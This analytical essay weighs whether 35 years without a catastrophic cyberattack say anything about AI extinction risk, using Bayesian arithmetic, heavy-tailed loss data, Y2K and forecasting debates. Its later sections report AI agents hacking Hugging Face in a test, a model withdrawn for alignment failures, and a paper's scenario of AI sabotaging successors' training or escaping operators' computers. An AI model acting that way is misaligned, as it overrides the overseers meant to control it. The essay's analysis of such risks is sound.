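In January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Healey predicted that any Russian attack would probably open with a cyber operation. He was right. On February 24, about an hour before the invasion began, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, although they kept generating electricity. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia.

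The timing was much as Wirtz would have expected, and one operation had again reached many victims. But Ukraine's forces kept fighting, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. The largest later disruption came in December 2023, when hackers shut down Kyivstar, the country's biggest mobile phone company, with about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been in the company's network since at least May. Most customers got their service back within days.

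A country that is already firing missiles gains little by hacking a substation. In Ukraine, missiles and drones did far more damage to the power system than cyberattacks did. The 2016 cyberattack on Kyiv cut off about 203 megawatts for little more than an hour. In 2024 Ukrainian officials said that Russian bombardment had destroyed about 9,000 megawatts of generating capacity that spring, over 40 times as much, and that repairs would take months or years.

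Maschmeyer (2022) argued in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. The war in Ukraine supports his argument so far, but we cannot tell from it what Russia would do to a country it wanted to hurt but was afraid to bomb.

Lewis wrote in 2020 that Iran might one day be able to do major damage by cyberattack, but would do so only once it had decided on a major armed conflict with the United States. The war between the two countries in 2026 tested that prediction. On February 28, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and an American missile hit a school in the city of Minab, killing around 180 children, according to NDTV's *Iran Avenges Minab School Massacre With Devastating Data Wipe Attack On US*.

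On March 11 a cyberattack disrupted tens of thousands of computers at Stryker, a Michigan medical equipment company, and halted much of its work around the world. Handala, a hacking group that researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, called the attack retaliation for Minab. The group claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 devices and stolen 51 terabytes of data.

Until then, hackers sympathetic to Iran had mostly defaced websites, according to Știrile ProTV's *Hackeri presupus iranieni au paralizat o mare companie din SUA* ("Allegedly Iranian hackers paralyzed a large US company"), which relays reporting by NBC News. A researcher at the security company Sophos thought the attackers had got into the system Stryker used to manage employees' devices and triggered its function for erasing lost phones. Stryker said it had found no malicious software and believed the incident was contained.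 The attack reached many devices at once, but like the 2012 attack on Aramco, it damaged data rather than machinery.

The hackers later claimed attacks that could do more harm. Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026) reported in June that a group had claimed responsibility for a nationwide outage of a platform that sends emergency alerts in major American cities, and for an attack on the National Weather Service's website just before a heat wave. People could die if an alert system failed in an emergency, but the group's claim does not prove that it caused the outage.

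In July, Press TV's *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026) reported the group's threat to keep attacking American industrial control systems. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in making Handala look formidable. Antipov's *Хакеры кричат «мы всё уничтожили», компании отвечают «да так, у Microsoft глюк»* ("Hackers shout 'we destroyed everything', companies reply 'just a Microsoft glitch'") (2026) gave some independent support for the claim that such attacks had taken place, reporting that analysts had linked a series of attacks on American industrial systems to Iranian cyber units. None of these attacks is known to have caused the deaths and destruction that Panetta described.

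Fear of retaliation is very unlikely to have been Iran's main reason for holding back, because its leader had just died in an airstrike, although it may still have feared attacks on its own power grid. More likely, Iran found such an attack too difficult to carry out. China has more resources and has had access to American networks for years, so the war with Iran is weak evidence about what China could do.

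### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in the effects they predict for three changes. AI tools or some other development could make skilled labor cheap. A war between great powers could weaken the fear of retaliation. Or the attacker could be a terrorist group or criminal gang, leaving the victim no state to retaliate against.

| Explanation | If skilled labor becomes cheap | If a great-power war begins | If the attacker has no state to protect |
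|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is hard | More attempts and more successes, though attackers still need access and a way to test their tools | Attackers rely on access they already have; hurried new attacks often fail | Few serious attacks unless the group can acquire the skills |
| The attacker gains little | Little change for states; more ransomware where it pays | More attacks that help armies and fleets | Criminals follow the money; groups that want destruction have a reason to try |
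| States fear retaliation or are waiting for war | Little change in peacetime | A sharp rise, probably at the start of the war | Nothing holds the group back except a lack of ability |
| Defenders have improved | Depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more | Well-defended targets hold out; neglected ones fail | The same defenses work, whoever attacks |
| Societies absorb the shock | More disruption, but no collapse unless attacks come faster than repairs | Slower recovery, especially if bombing destroys equipment too | Deaths are possible, but a single attack does not cause collapse |

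## What decades without a catastrophe can and cannot prove

No cyberattack has fitted Leon Panetta's description in the 35 years since Winn Schwartau testified in 1991. Arithmetic can partly show how much that proves. Suppose the chance of such an attack was p every year, however many years had passed without one. The chance of no attack would then be 1 − p in any one year and (1 − p)^35 over all 35.

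| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 35 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

If a catastrophic cyberattack had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of going 35 years without one would be only about 2.5 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would be about 70 percent. By convention, statisticians reject an annual probability p if it would produce 35 years without an attack less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^35 = 0.05 gives a limit of about 8 percent a year. The record is compatible with any probability below that limit, including some that should worry a government. At 1 percent a year, the next 35 years would have a 30 percent chance of at least one attack.

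Decades without such an attack are strong evidence against claims that one was imminent. A 50 percent chance of an attack within three years is equivalent to about 21 percent a year. If that had been the true risk since 1991, the chance of reaching 2026 without an attack would have been about 1 in 3,000. The same record is very weak evidence against Panetta's claim that an attack "could" happen.

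### How far the silence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it compares two hypotheses:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. For example, the first hypothesis might be a 10 percent yearly chance of catastrophe and the second a 1 percent chance. The probability of no catastrophe since 1991 is then 2.5 percent under the first and 70 percent under the second, a ratio of about 1 to 28. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1991 should now give the first a probability of about 3 percent. Someone who began at 9 to 1 in favor of the first should still give it about 24 percent, so two reasonable people can disagree after seeing the same quiet decades.

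The result is very different when the comparison is between annual risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The chance of 35 years without a catastrophe is about 70 percent at the higher risk and 97 percent at the lower one, so a person who started at even odds would reduce their probability for the higher figure only to about 42 percent. The 35-year record is therefore only weak evidence about a tenfold difference in risk.

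### Where the calculation breaks down

The annual chance of a catastrophe may have changed over time. If it was 0.1 percent for 30 years and then jumped to 10 percent for the next five, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in all 35 years would be 0.999^30 × 0.9^5, or about 57 percent. So a long record without a catastrophe can easily continue for several years after the risk rises. Healey and Jervis raise the same problem when they warn that the calm comes from decades of peace among the major powers, because we can learn little from peaceful years about the risk during a war.

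Rates do change this much in practice. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and losses of personal data, mostly in the United States. The number of incidents grew explosively from 2000 until July 2006 and then leveled off, while the mix of large and small ones hardly changed. Rates can also fall. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, use a list of 24 cyber incidents from the past 30 years that each cost at least $800 million. Incidents between 1998 and 2004 account for 82 percent of the total losses.

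The calculation also gives a year with a narrow escape the same weight as one in which nobody tried anything. In 2016, for example, Sandworm's tool for disabling protective relays in Kyiv failed because of a programming mistake. An alternative is to count attempts. Hackers tried to cut or damage electricity supplies in at least the five Ukrainian and Polish operations described earlier, and none caused a lasting national blackout. But five failures in five attempts would rule out only a success rate above about 45 percent. Even that conclusion may be too strong, since it is doubtful that any of the five was meant to black out a whole country. If nobody has yet attempted the attack Panetta described, there are no trials from which to estimate its success rate.

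Finally, the count has to use a definition fixed in advance. If NotPetya qualified as a cyber Pearl Harbor, the record would contain one event instead of none, and the upper limit would rise from about 8 percent a year to about 13 percent. If data breaches qualified, cyber Pearl Harbors would be routine. Skeptics can also cheat by making the definition stricter after each serious attack.

### Why the largest loss so far may not be the limit

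Counting only whether the predicted catastrophe happened ignores how bad the other events were. Cyber losses have a heavy tail, which means that a few events account for most of the total, so the worst loss on record seems to be a poor guide to the worst possible. The record is a better guide for quantities like height, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

The simplest model of a heavy tail is a power law. Above some threshold u, the chance that a loss exceeds a larger amount x is

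P(loss > x) = (u / x)^a

where a is the tail exponent. Setting x to ten times the threshold gives 10^(−a). With an exponent of 0.7, 20 percent of the losses that pass the threshold also pass ten times the threshold. With 1.5, only 3 percent do. When a is 1 or less, the model has no finite average. In practice, this means that the average of the recorded losses never settles down, because one new event can outweigh all the earlier ones.

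Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyzed about 61,000 losses reported to the French gendarmerie, which polices rural and outlying areas. Henderson and colleagues used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in their data from each year.

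| Study | What it measured | Tail exponent | Chance of exceeding ten times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities exposed per incident | 0.7 | 20% |
| Henderson and colleagues | Insured victims per event | 0.74 | 18% |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Money lost per complaint | 1.24 | 6% |

Only the French study measured financial losses, and its threshold was about €10,000, so its exponent may not hold for losses in the billions. A second method applied to the same complaints was consistent with exponents from about 0.7 to 1.8. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that the exponent for financial losses from 2008 to 2020 varied widely by type of incident, and that losses from some types were consistent with an infinite average.

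The power law may be the wrong model. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), other researchers have fitted the sizes of data breaches with curves whose tails thin out faster or stop at a maximum. Henderson and colleagues tested two such curves, and both fitted slightly better than the power law, though not by enough to choose between them. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

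The exponent strongly affects how likely a record without a catastrophe is. Twenty-four incidents cost at least $800 million. With an exponent of 0.74, we would expect 0.8 losses at least a hundred times that size, or $80 billion, and the chance of seeing none would be about 45 percent. With an exponent of 1.24, that chance would be about 92 percent. The absence of an $80 billion cyberattack is unsurprising either way, but if the lower exponent is right, the world has been somewhat lucky.

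Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event a hundred times as large as the biggest of 2020 to 2024 should occur about once every 206 years and cost roughly $200 billion. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Their model also predicts an event ten times as large as the biggest only once every 28 years, but the historical list has nine losses that large since 1998. They attribute the gap to the heavy losses before 2005 and to the weak link between the number of victims and the financial loss. The dollar figure is also doubtful, because they assume that the largest recent event cost $2 billion, less than half of Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage.

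None of these studies measured deaths or broken machinery. Extending a curve from small events to huge ones assumes that the same process produces both. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty update that reaches more customers, but less so for a blackout that lasts months, because wrecking transformers takes skills that stealing data does not.

### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

The absence of a catastrophe is also hard to interpret when people acted on the warning. Nothing happens whether they removed a real danger or the danger was imaginary, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. A warning that worked will look mistaken afterwards, which is called the preparedness paradox.

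The standard example is Y2K. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s people warned that power, banking and air traffic systems might fail together at midnight on December 31, 1999. The research company Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The failures that occurred were minor. A system that processed images from American spy satellites stopped working for some hours. Over the following months, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

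Programmers who had spent years on Y2K repairs could fairly say they had prevented worse. One test of this is what happened in countries that did much less. Italy started late, and Russia and Ukraine spent far less than the United States. The US State Department was worried enough to let nonessential embassy staff leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova before the new year. None of these countries suffered a serious breakdown. *The Y2K Scare* (2005), by the Australian economist John Quiggin, makes this comparison and argues that much of the repair work was unnecessary.

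The comparison isn't quite fair, because the low spenders generally depended less on computers. They could also use software that manufacturers had already repaired for richer customers and copy methods that others had paid to develop. So their experience is good evidence against the most frightening predictions, but it does not show that a large American bank could safely have done nothing.

The lack of a disaster on poorly defended American networks is a weaker test of warnings than the year 2000 was. The date change reached every unrepaired computer on the same night, whereas a hostile government can choose when to attack.

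### Records that nobody could write

Unlike a cyber Pearl Harbor, human extinction would leave no witnesses, and some philosophers think this undermines any comfort people take from having survived so far. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, wrote that earlier estimates based on Earth's long survival give "a false sense of security", because observers can exist only where disaster has not struck. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur. The Cold Button Issues blog post *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the idea to prophets of doom, whom people can only ever see proved wrong because nobody would be left if one were right.

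The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). In one of his examples, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting before each generation, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Histories with many eruptions usually end early, so in the histories where people survive, eruptions came before only about 1 generation in 11. The true rate is 5.5 times that, so it seems that survivors should multiply the rate they observe by 5.5.

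Thomas accepts the arithmetic but says it leaves out half the evidence. Surviving for many generations suggests that eruptions are rare, since frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone. He shows that the two effects cancel out, so survivors can use the observed frequency without correcting it. He also imagines a Martian who has studied Earth's history but whose life never depended on it. She and an Earthling know the same facts about the eruptions, and he sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions.

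A reader of the Cold Button Issues post made a similar point with a coin. Suppose many people each have a blue tile and flip a biased coin hundreds of times, and each head brings some risk that their tile gets painted red. People whose tiles are still blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would predict. The reader argued that each of them should still estimate the bias from the heads they counted. The blogger replied that someone with a red tile can observe it, whereas a dead person observes nothing. The reader agreed that the cases differ but could not see why the difference should change the estimate.

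Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, although part of it depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from their own existence. But his conclusion does little to settle the risk from AI, because survival is weaker evidence of safety when people have been exposed to the danger for less time. Humans have lived with natural hazards for about 200,000 years, and by Thomas's calculation, surviving that long favors a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of a million. Only four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the calculation used for cyberattacks, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 53 percent, and systems that were too weak to cause a catastrophe provided no real test.

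A lack of surviving witnesses cannot explain the 35 years without a cyber Pearl Harbor, because people would have survived such an attack and reported it.

### Which past cases to compare AI with

Because AI has so little record of its own, people estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from a reference class, a set of past cases that they think resemble AI. Which class they choose largely determines their estimate.

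Some people compare warnings about AI to old fears about technology. At The New York Times's DealBook Summit in 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once seen everything from trains to electricity as the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that rail travel could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers protested against overhead wires after a lineman was electrocuted in public in 1889. But both groups feared only local harm, and the New Yorkers' fear was justified.

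The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match, because some people did expect it to destroy the Earth. A man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop it, saying it might create a black hole. Physicists had examined the possibility and explained publicly why it was not a danger. AI specialists have not agreed that AI is safe in this sense, and some of the most prominent signed the 2023 statement about extinction. The old scares show that public alarm can go beyond the evidence, but they include almost no cases in which leading experts expected extinction and were wrong.

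At the same summit, the journalist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" in which people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. Bayes' rule partly supports this reaction, because a warning is evidence only if the person is more likely to give it when the danger is real. Someone who shouts "wolf" every night, whether or not there is one, provides no information, so listeners should ignore the shout and go on believing what they believed before it. By the same reasoning, the failures of the cyber warnings are a reason to give less weight to an official's unsupported assertion about AI, but they are not evidence that AI is safe.

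The cyber warnings are a better reference class than trains for predictions that people will use AI to attack infrastructure, although AI may be changing the yearly chance. They have much less bearing on loss of control, because the cyber record contains no test of what happens when a system acts against its operators.

Others prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since August 1945, and 81 years without use put the upper limit on the chance of use at about 3.6 percent a year. Near misses make that record less reassuring. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Had he reported an attack, others would still have had to decide whether to respond, so nobody knows how close the world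 came to war. The nuclear case shows how decades without a catastrophe can conceal serious danger. However, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already proved what nuclear weapons could do, while no event has shown what an AI system could do if it escaped human control.

### Whether anyone can put a number on extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think none of these classes can support a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

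Forecasters can argue from past cases, as car insurers do, but extinction by AI is too unlike anything that has happened for this to work. They can also argue from a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate cyber losses in much the same way, but no physical law supports their extrapolation. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither such a law nor a record of smaller extinctions to extrapolate from.

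Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to change one another's minds, but the institute reported that few did. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero.

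Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people for exaggerating rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the two predict different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. If they answer the same questions, as people in tournaments do, a similar calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand. The argument still holds, because even that many forecasts would be impractical to collect.

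Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but they leave these out because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for deciding policy, but it isn't a way to estimate the risk.

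Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that assigning probabilities to unique events is useful, including for policy. A summary of her post adds that probabilities make it possible to see who consistently predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good argument for forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It is weaker for extinction, because nobody would be alive to score a forecast that came true. Numbers do at least expose disagreement, since people who put the risk at 3 percent and at 0.38 percent could both say "AI could cause extinction." Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, praised the 2023 statement on extinction as "admirably blunt" for giving no figure, although they strongly disagreed with it.

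A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The same problem applies to citing the cyber record against warnings of extinction. If AI is too unlike anything in the past for history to support a 10 percent estimate of that risk, then 35 years of mistaken cyber warnings cannot support an estimate near zero either.

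## AI catastrophe warnings put to the same tests

Readers can check whether a warning of AI catastrophe is testable before anyone knows whether it is true. Most of the cyber warnings came without a date, a probability or evidence that outsiders could inspect. Five prominent AI warnings do better than the cyber warnings on some of the six questions and just as badly on others.

The oldest of these warnings is the one-sentence statement about extinction from May 2023. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI systems take over all computer programming and then, during 2027, become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything. In one of the story's two endings, the AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels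 and data centers, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("AI apocalypse postponed?"), a Croatian article relaying reporting by The Guardian.

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives had also signed, and that the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary.

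Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down now. He was reacting partly to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

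Later that month, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considered what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a speedup that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They warn that people could lose control of the resulting systems and that, in the extreme case, this could lead to human extinction.

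The table has the same columns as the one for the cyber warnings, and its marks again cover only the passages described here.

| Warning | Outcome defined? | Date? | Probability? | Causal steps? | Evidence open? | What the speakers stood to gain | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | None offered | Company heads: influence over regulation; academics: little | The president of the European Commission repeated it; no extinction |
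| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Yes: extinction in one of two endings | Yes: 2027 for superintelligence, 2030 for extinction | Partly: median dates, but no figure for extinction | Yes | Mostly; the authors had to guess some company data | Attention for a research group | The authors graded their 2025 predictions and moved their dates later |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No | No | No | No | None offered | A slowdown that would also bind rivals | Amodei took up the idea |
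| Amodei, September 2026 | Partly: a botnet across the internet | Yes: 6 to 12 months | No; "could" | Partly: similar misbehavior with more capability | Partly: outsiders investigated the Hugging Face hack | Trust in Anthropic before a possible share sale | OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators; the period ends in September 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Partly: years of progress in months | Partly: mid-2028 for one milestone | Partly: ranges for one input | Yes for the speedup, barely for the harm | Partly: calculations yes, company data no | Four of the 22 list an AI company as an employer | Too early to score |

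### Wording that is hard to prove wrong

Amodei's warning comes closest to a prediction that people can soon check. But he wrote only that agents "could be capable of" taking over the internet. A year without a takeover would not prove him wrong, because agents might have that ability and not use it. He also called for safety measures that would make a takeover less likely. If companies adopt them and nothing happens, people will argue, as they did about Y2K, over whether the precautions worked or the danger was exaggerated.

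None of the five warnings gives a probability of catastrophe, and the July letter does not describe a catastrophe. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's corporate statement on the letter, in which the company expects that the world may need to slow AI "at some point in the future". The statement gives no date by which this expectation could be proved wrong.

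Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that an intelligence explosion is "tricky" to define precisely, and they leave the definition for later work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, found that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may still disagree even when they see the same data. It warns that people may be unable to detect or rule out an extreme speedup in advance.

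### From faster research to mass death

The paper on the intelligence explosion explains its causal steps in much more detail than any of the cyber warnings did. It describes a loop in which better AI systems do more of the research, which produces still better systems. Four obstacles could break this loop: discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a model can take three months or more.

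Chan and colleagues put the contest between extra labor and harder discoveries into an equation:

dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β + 1)

Here A is the quality of AI software, t is time and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research labor speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

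The calculation uses 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the averages from an earlier study of three areas of AI research. Each doubling of A then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

The uncertainty in r is large enough to reverse this result. The central estimates for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two areas the 90 percent range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made research labor look more productive than it was. Chan and colleagues list both problems, along with reasons why r might be higher than estimated. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and assumes that AI already does all the research.

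Their most quotable number resembles the Pentagon's 250,000 intrusions. They estimate that a single company could soon run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. To get this, they divide the text that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day, measured in small units called tokens, by the amount an AI system produces on a task that would take a researcher a day:

10 trillion tokens ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

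As with the Pentagon's figure, the total depends heavily on the divisor. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. GovAI, the research organization where Chan works, omits this assumption from its online summary. But Chan and colleagues published the full calculation, so readers can see what the total depends on.

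Chan and colleagues spend much less effort on how an intelligence explosion would kill people than on the early steps. They suggest that AI systems might sabotage the training of their successors, or escape from their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain, and that this could "potentially lead to a range of catastrophic outcomes". They explain the early steps far better than Panetta did, but they leave a similar gap near the end.

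### Evidence that the companies hold

Much of the evidence for the speedup comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26 percent of its AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Outsiders cannot yet check these figures. Chan and colleagues want governments to require such reports because much of the data exists only inside the companies.

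Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). George Smith complained about secrecy in similar terms in 1998.

But outsiders can examine more of this evidence than they could of Eligible Receiver, whose papers stayed secret for about twenty years. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident the month after it happened. METR also tests companies' models. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. OpenAI has agreed to at least some version of this, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Those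 evaluators could tell the public whether the companies' figures, both alarming and reassuring, are accurate.

### Lewis and the history of panics

James Lewis, who dismissed warnings of cyber catastrophe in 2020, later called warnings of AI doom the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, writers predicted famine and said the Earth could not support 4 billion people. It now has 8 billion. Lewis blames these panics on the memory of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and companies and commentators who have learned that frightening stories attract an audience.

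His essay on cyberattacks was stronger because it gave reasons why particular attacks would fail and why governments would hold back. In the AI essay he says the warnings are wrong and then explains why people make them, but those explanations could all be true even if the warnings were right.

Lewis also builds his list from predictions that failed, so it cannot show how often such predictions fail. He mocks a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that about 14.9 million more people than expected died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was much closer than he suggests. He also accepts that nuclear weapons posed a real threat to humanity's existence, so by his own account a catastrophe that has not happened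 can still have been a real danger.

### Whether the warnings serve the industry

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives talk about future extinction so that politicians focus less on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that follows automated decision-making, considers this more effective than the tobacco industry's method. In 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research.

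Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training new language models, but none of the executives who signed paused their own work. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules companies had written in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act a few months later.

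This sequence fits his theory, but it does not show that the warnings caused the weakening. The final law also gave the makers of the most powerful models duties that were not in the Commission's first draft in 2021. If the executives were using talk of extinction to avoid regulation, the plan partly backfired. Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes the AI companies' opposite approach as a sign of cunning, but it could equally mean that some of their leaders are worried.

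The theory also fits some warnings better than others. In September, Amodei wrote that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile "voluntarily work together to set standards", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That is close to what Kayser-Bril would expect. But in November he proposed legislation to require outside testing and limit how fast AI could improve itself, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to suggest.

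A company might still want such a law if the law held back its rivals. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, points out that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the most advanced AI, and an agreed slowdown could help them stay ahead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. Professional interest is harder to see in the intelligence-explosion paper. Most of its authors work at universities or research groups, and Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026) ("Researchers call for state control").

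### What the warnings cost the people who give them

A warning is more convincing if the speaker makes a sacrifice for it that an insincere person would refuse to make. Panetta made no such sacrifice. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, which put at risk shares that he said made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let its former employees keep their shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

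In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, backed him. Christiano had long expected AI to develop gradually and people to make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A warning from someone who used to be calmer is more informative than one from someone who has always been alarmed. Still, Christiano was taking a job with the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit when he gave his warning, so he did not sacrifice his career to give it. Sacrifices like Kokotajlo's are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, and the FBI officials who passed on reports of April Fool's viruses probably believed them too.

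Companies have suffered setbacks as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training its models. In the fall, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have been its most advanced model, because of what Zvi Mowshowitz called "alignment failures" in *AI #188*, a post on his blog thezvi. The term means that the model did not reliably behave as its makers intended.

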